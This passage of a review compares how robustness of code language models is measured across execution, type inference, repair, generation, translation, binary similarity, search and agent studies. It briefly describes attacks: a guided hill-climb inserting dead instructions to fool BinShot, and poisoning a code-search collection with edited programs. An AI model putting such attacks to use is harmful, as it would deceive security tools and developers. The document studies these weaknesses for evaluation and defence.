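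Some studies compare attacks by how useful their examples are for training. *Detecting LLM-generated Code with Subtle Modification by Adversarial Training* (2025) fine-tunes a detector of code written by language models on examples from different attacks, measures its accuracy on an evaluation set, and concludes that examples from its own attack, MIST, improve robustness most. Such a comparison can identify the better training set, but to show that a detector has become harder to fool, the researchers would have to generate new evaluation examples for each fine-tuned detector.

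*Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks via Fine-tuning* (2026) alters its data at the character, word and sentence levels, and uses all three for both fine-tuning and evaluation. When the levels match, a higher score may only mean that the model handles the kinds of changes it was trained on, such as typing errors. Training on two levels and testing on the third would show whether the improvement extends to a kind of change the model wasn't trained on.

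## What do these measurements say about current language models for code?

Much of the evidence comes from classifiers such as CodeBERT, which researchers train for one task and can attack thousands of times. Studies from 2025 and 2026 also cover general language models and more tasks, such as predicting a program's output, repairing bugs and translating code. Most of these studies report averages over a few edited versions, which show that edits can change a model's answers but reveal little about the worst case.

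### Code execution

*How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, from April 2026, has the strictest score of these studies. It tests whether 14 language models can work out what a program returns. The programs come from CRUXEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, each with one input. The researchers altered each input to get ten new ones and ran the function on them to find the correct outputs. This worked for 684 functions. Their strict score, program-level strict robustness (PSR), is

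PSR = (1/N) · Σₚ Πᵢ c(p, i),

where c(p, i) is 1 if the model predicts the correct output of program p on new input i, and 0 if not. The product over the ten inputs is 1 only if all ten predictions are correct.

The last column of the table is the average accuracy raised to the tenth power, which is what PSR would be if a model's errors were spread evenly and independently over all programs.

| Model | Original input | Average over new inputs | PSR | PSR if errors were independent |
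|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.10% | 99.36% | 97.16% | 93.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.78% | 96.61% | 82.75% | 70.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.12% | 79.61% | 56.14% | 10.2% |
| Nemotron 14B | 67.25% | 65.06% | 33.48% | 1.4% |

PSR is well below the average for three of the four models, but far above what it would be if errors were independent. Errors therefore cluster in particular programs, with a model getting some programs right on every input and others wrong on several. The average does not determine how strongly errors cluster. Nemotron 7B had a higher average on the new inputs than Qwen2.5 Math 7B (43.26% versus 33.27%) but a lower PSR (4.39% versus 11.11%).

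PSR varies the inputs but does not change the program's text, so it does not measure robustness to semantics-preserving edits. Each new input has its own correct answer, and some inputs are harder than others. Randomness in the model's output can also lower the score, as it does with Robust Pass.

In a separate experiment, the same researchers did edit the program text. They renamed all identifiers to common names from popular Python projects and made four kinds of structural change, such as inserting dead code. They ran the edited programs to check that the output was unchanged. The scores are plain averages.

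| Model | Unedited | Renaming | Structural edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.24% | 98.37% | 95.79% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.20% | 93.88% | 87.92% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.24% | 75.75% | 76.40% |
| Nemotron 14B | 68.63% | 66.13% | 57.87% |

Robust accuracy cannot exceed average accuracy on the edited versions. If an attacker can choose the names, robust accuracy with this prompt is therefore at most 75.75% for GPT-5.2 and 98.37% for Gemini 3 Pro, and it could be much lower for both.

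GPT-5.2's drop may have little to do with the edits. The researchers also tried a prompt that told the models to keep track of types and to consider exceptions, the errors that stop a program. With this prompt, GPT-5.2 scored 76.17% on the original inputs and 75.98% on the new ones. Changing the instructions alone lowered its score about as much as renaming every identifier had, and changing the inputs as well made almost no further difference. Its 99% score seems to depend on the exact form of the original benchmark question. The model may have seen the questions in training, but the researchers found no full explanation. In about 4% of the cases it had previously got right, the model now wrongly predicted an exception.

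The prompt mattered even more for inputs that crash the program, which PSR excludes. GPT-5.2 identified the correct exception in 14.77% of these cases with the original prompt and in 80.58% with a prompt that mentioned exceptions. A fair test of renaming would therefore repeat the comparison under several prompts.

### Type inference, and absolute against relative scores

*Evaluating Program Semantics Reasoning with Type Inference in System F* introduced TF-Bench, a set of 188 functions from Haskell's standard library. The model is given a function's code and the types of everything it calls, and must produce the function's own type. Each task has one rewritten version that replaces all meaningful names with neutral labels such as `T1` and `f1` but keeps everything needed to derive the answer. The compiler checks whether the model's answer is equivalent to the correct type, so differences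 in wording do not matter.

The table shows four of the 64 models. For each, it gives the average over three runs and the benchmark's robustness score, which is accuracy without meaningful names divided by accuracy with them. All of the models date from spring 2025 or earlier.

| Model | With names | Without names | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.42% | 55.85% | 61.77% |
| o3 | 81.91% | 52.66% | 64.29% |
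| o3-mini | 90.43% | 48.40% | 53.52% |
| GPT-4o | 84.57% | 38.12% | 45.08% |

The ratio ranks o3 first, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved more tasks in both versions. The two models differ by only six tasks in the version without names, which could be due to chance, but a relative score can reverse a ranking however large the test set is. Two invented models, each tested on 100 programs, show how.

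| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unedited programs | 90% | 60% |
| Estimated robust accuracy | 54% | 48% |
| Relative drop | 40% | 20% |

Model A stays correct under every edit tried on 54 programs, compared with 48 for model B, so A is better by the absolute score. But B is better by the relative score, because it loses only 12 of its 60 correct answers while A loses 36 of its 90. A's relative drop would be zero if it had gotten those 36 programs wrong before any edits.

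A developer needs the absolute score to know how often a model will be right, however the code is written. The relative score is more useful to a researcher who wants to know how much of a model's success depends on names. Publishing both accuracies lets readers calculate either score.

### Program repair

In program repair, a model receives a faulty program and must correct it. Rabbi and Yang (2026), in *HEJ-Robust*, applied eight kinds of edit to a benchmark of 164 short Java programs with deliberately inserted bugs, producing 1,450 edited programs. Some edits produced several versions of the same program (swapping the two sides of a comparison produced 603 in total), while the renaming edits changed only one identifier per program. To keep the new names natural, Rabbi and Yang generated them with CodeBERT and a related model.

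The tested models were two sizes of PLBART and three of CodeT5, all fine-tuned for repair and much older and smaller than current language models. Each model wrote ten candidate repairs per bug, and a bug counted as fixed if at least one passed the tests (Pass@10). The scores are averages for each kind of edit, not the worst case across all eight.

Rabbi and Yang report that renaming one local variable had the largest effect, reducing Pass@10 by 50.5% to 57.3%, depending on the model. For CodeT5-base, Pass@10 fell from 24.81% to 12.28%. Inserting a try-catch block reduced Pass@10 by 10% to 43%, and most other edits changed it by less than 10%.

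The published percentages appear to have the wrong denominator. One of the edits applied to only seven bugs, so the scores for it should be multiples of 1/7, such as 14.3% or 28.6%, but the paper gives 12.5%, 22.22% and 30%. These equal 1/8, 2/9 and 3/10, which suggests that the number of fixed bugs was added to the total before dividing. All ten scores for renaming local variables fit the same pattern. If so, CodeT5-base fixed 33 of 100 bugs before the renaming and 14 after it, and the five models lost 57.6% to 62.5% of their fixes.

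It is also unclear why renaming a parameter changed Pass@10 by less than 6% in either direction, even though the new names were chosen by the same method. Rabbi and Yang suggest that fine-tuned models rely heavily on familiar identifier patterns, but parameter names follow such patterns too. It would be useful to apply the human-written fix to each renamed program and run the tests, because a renaming that missed one occurrence would make every repair fail.

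The study also shows that textual similarity is a poor substitute for tests. When local variables were renamed, CodeT5-base's score on CodeBLEU, which measures how closely generated code resembles a reference solution, fell only from 82.02 to 81.58, while the share of bugs fixed fell by half or more.

### Code generation and translation

In *Benchmarking and Revisiting Code Generation Assessment*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025; not the team that built ReCode) altered the prompts of the 164 HumanEval tasks using ten strategies, including typing errors, synonyms, paraphrases by GPT-4o, and adding or removing examples. They made up to ten versions of each prompt per strategy, which gave 12,834 prompts. Five open models with 6.7 to 8 billion parameters, the newest of them Llama 3.1, each wrote ten programs for every prompt.

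The study reports average pass rates, and also the highest pass rate among a task's versions, which is the opposite of a worst case. A third measure, mutation bias, is the average size of the change in the number of correct programs:

mutation bias = mean over altered prompts of |correct programs with the altered prompt − correct programs with the original|.

The formula ignores the direction of each change, so random variation can't cancel out. If a model had a 50% chance of success on every attempt, whatever the prompt, two batches of ten programs would differ by 1.76 correct programs on average, giving a mutation bias of 1.76 even though the edits had no effect. The models ran at a temperature of 0.8, so the measure needs the control with repeated runs on unedited prompts.

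Some of the edits also change the task. In the paper's opening example, adding an instruction to avoid the empty string raised the number of correct programs from three to six out of ten. That instruction adds information about the required behaviour, so the gain could come from a clearer task.

*Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* found much smaller effects for translation from C to Rust. The researchers applied 51 kinds of edit to 50 C files and translated the results with a system that used GPT-4o mini. Thirty of the files were internal code from the car industry that was probably not in the model's training data. The system compiled each translation, compared its behaviour with the original's on many generated inputs, and sent any errors back to the model, for up to five attempts.

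Without edits, the system had a pass@5 of 0.79. The average over random sets of 20 versions was almost the same, and without the feedback it fell by only 0.01. The most harmful edit used a language model to move blocks of code into separate functions.

However, pass@5 can considerably understate fragility. If the chance of success in a single run fell from 60% to 50%, pass@5 would fall only from 99.0% to 96.9%. The researchers also compared the lowest and highest results for each file within every set of 20 versions and found a wide gap. The lowest results correspond to ReCode's Robust Pass, except that here the set includes the unedited file. Choosing the best version instead raised pass@5 by up to 9% over the unedited files.

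The researchers argue that the worst case matters less when a system can check its own output. Such a system could translate several versions of the same file and keep a translation that passes. This is only as reliable as the check. Here, a pass means that the check found no difference between the two programs within a time limit, which does not prove that they are equivalent.

### Binary similarity and code search

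Tools for binary code similarity decide whether two compiled functions do the same job, for instance to find a known vulnerability in a program without its source code. Uhm and colleagues made up to 16 edited versions of each of 620 compiled programs, 9,565 in total, and tested six specialised models, none of which is a general language model.

A model's robustness can depend heavily on the kind of edit. When the researchers reordered a function's blocks of instructions, the recall of a model called BinShot (the share of matching pairs it found) fell from 0.972 to 0.036. The other five models lost at most 0.067 in recall. BinShot does not use the control-flow graph, which records how execution can pass between blocks. Genius, which does use it, lost 0.045 when the researchers reordered the blocks but 0.673 when an edit rewrote the control flow. BinShot was comparatively robust to that edit.

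These figures are averages for each kind of edit, but the study also includes a guided search against BinShot, a hill climb that tries to make a function look like an unrelated target by inserting instructions that never run. With at most 20 inserted instructions, the success rate ranged from 61.1% to 98.3% across ten target functions, and with 100 it was at least 98.9% for all ten.

In code search, an attack can succeed without changing the correct program. *Vulnerable Code Search* replaced 10% of the irrelevant programs in a search collection with versions edited to look relevant. It prepared the edits with CodeT5+ and then tested other models on them. OASIS, Nomic-embed-code and Voyage-code-3 placed the correct program among the first five results for more than 90% of queries before the attack and less than 15% after it.

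This is a severe failure of the search engine, but it isn't a measure of robust accuracy as defined here. The edited programs are ranked against the correct answer, and a single one near the top can affect many queries.

### The newest models tested

The most recent models in these studies appear in *A Jagged Frontier* (August 2026), which tests Claude Opus 4.5, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5 and Qwen 3.6-27B as coding agents. Coding agents read and change whole software projects to resolve reported problems. Each model worked with two scaffolds, mini-SWE agent and OpenCode. A scaffold is the software that lets a model open files, run commands and see the results. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two collections of problems from real projects.

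The researchers renamed identifiers, inserted dead code and rewrote control flow at random. They ran each agent several times on both the original and the edited code, and compared the share of problems it resolved in each. Unlike most of the other studies, this design separates the effect of the edits from ordinary variation between runs.

All four models were susceptible to the edits, but to different degrees, and their ranking changed with the scaffold. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen was among the most robust models with mini-SWE agent but the most fragile with OpenCode. Robustness therefore depended on the combination of model and scaffold. For example, a scaffold might search for files by name or change how much of the surrounding code the model sees, and either could affect how much a renaming matters.

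The edits in this study are random, so its results measure how the agents perform under typical rewrites. An attacker who chose the edits could do more damage. A brief literature search in October 2026 found no guided worst-case search, and no certificate, for a language model released in 2026. Such results may still exist, since researchers have begun to test repair agents adversarially, for instance in *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities* (2026). Without such results, the robust accuracy of the newest models is unknown. The attack results for CodeBERT and similar models are not a substitute, because those models are far smaller and do different tasks.

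### Which scores are comparable

| Task | Newest models | What changes | Versions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code execution | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro | the input | 10 per program | all correct |
| Code execution | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro | names or structure | one renamed, plus structural edits | average |
| Type inference | o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | all names | 1 per task | ratio of averages |
| Repair | PLBART, CodeT5 | one of eight edits | 1,450 from 164 programs | average |
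| Generation | Llama 3.1 8B | the prompt | up to 10 per strategy | average and best |
| Translation | GPT-4o mini | code and comments | sets of 20 | average, worst and best |
| Binary similarity | BinShot, Trex | machine instructions | up to 16 per program | average; guided search |
| Code search | Voyage-code-3 | competing programs | 10% of irrelevant programs | average after a transferred attack |
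| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5, Qwen 3.6-27B | names or structure | random sample | average over runs |

Models cannot be ranked by comparing scores from different rows of the table. When researchers renamed identifiers, GPT-5.2 lost 23.5 percentage points and CodeT5-base, in the repair study, lost 12.5. As a share of its original score, however, CodeT5-base lost more (50.5%, against 24% for GPT-5.2). Neither comparison shows which model is more fragile, because GPT-5.2 predicted program outputs after every identifier had been renamed, while CodeT5-base repaired bugs after only one had been renamed.

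Comparisons within a row are much safer. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 were tested on the same programs with the same kinds of edit and the same prompt, and the difference under renaming, more than 22 points, is too large to be chance. The result holds only for that prompt and those edits. A stronger search could lower one model's score far more than the other's, as the attacks on older models showed.

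### Are larger or more accurate models more robust?

The evidence on model size is mixed. In ReCode, larger CodeGen models had higher Robust Pass scores, but more of their answers changed. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a thesis that includes the ReCode study, repeats ReCode's conclusion that greater size can improve worst-case performance. That conclusion is based only on models from 2022 or earlier.

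TF-Bench offers some support from newer models. For Qwen2.5, the ratio of accuracy without names to accuracy with them rises from 23% at 1.5 billion parameters to 32% at 7 billion and 49% for the largest version tested. For the later Qwen3 models, the ratio hardly changes, from 49.68% at 30 billion parameters to 51.87% at 235 billion.

Rabbi and Yang conclude that robustness does not correlate with model size and that larger models often lose more of their score, but their results only partly support this. CodeT5-large lost a smaller share of its score than CodeT5-small under all seven edits with enough data to count. It lost a smaller share than the middle-sized CodeT5-base under four of those edits and a larger share under three.

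GPT-5 Nano and GPT-5.2 are the clearest counterexample. OpenAI markets Nano as a small, efficient model, but it scored 93.88% after renaming, compared with 75.75% for GPT-5.2. The researchers suggest that Nano may be a compressed version of GPT-5, and that compression may have made it less tied to its training examples. This is a guess, since OpenAI has not published the models' sizes. GPT-5.2's sensitivity to the prompt may explain the gap instead.

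Higher accuracy doesn't guarantee robustness. In TF-Bench, o3-mini was more accurate than o3 with meaningful names and less accurate without them. Further training on code raised the accuracy of a Mistral model with 22 billion parameters from 61.17% to 63.30% with meaningful names, but lowered it from 19.68% to 11.17% without them. Training on mathematics, by contrast, raised both accuracies in all three models tested. Liu and colleagues found that Llama 3, a general model, was more robust in some settings than CodeLlama, which is specialised for code.

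Letting a model reason at length before answering helped more when the names were missing. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points with names and by 20.7 without them. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the gains were 2.7 and 9.0 points. A model that works through the types step by step presumably relies less on the hints in names.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of score. Robust accuracy can't exceed ordinary accuracy, so a weak model has a low absolute score, while a larger model that solves more tasks can score higher. Relative scores remove this advantage, and larger models do better on them less consistently. Isolating the effect of size would require comparing models from one family, trained on the same data and attacked with the same edits and search budget. The CodeT5 and Qwen2.5 comparisons come closest, and in both the largest model kept a greater share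 of its score than the smallest. However, neither comparison included a search for the worst edit.
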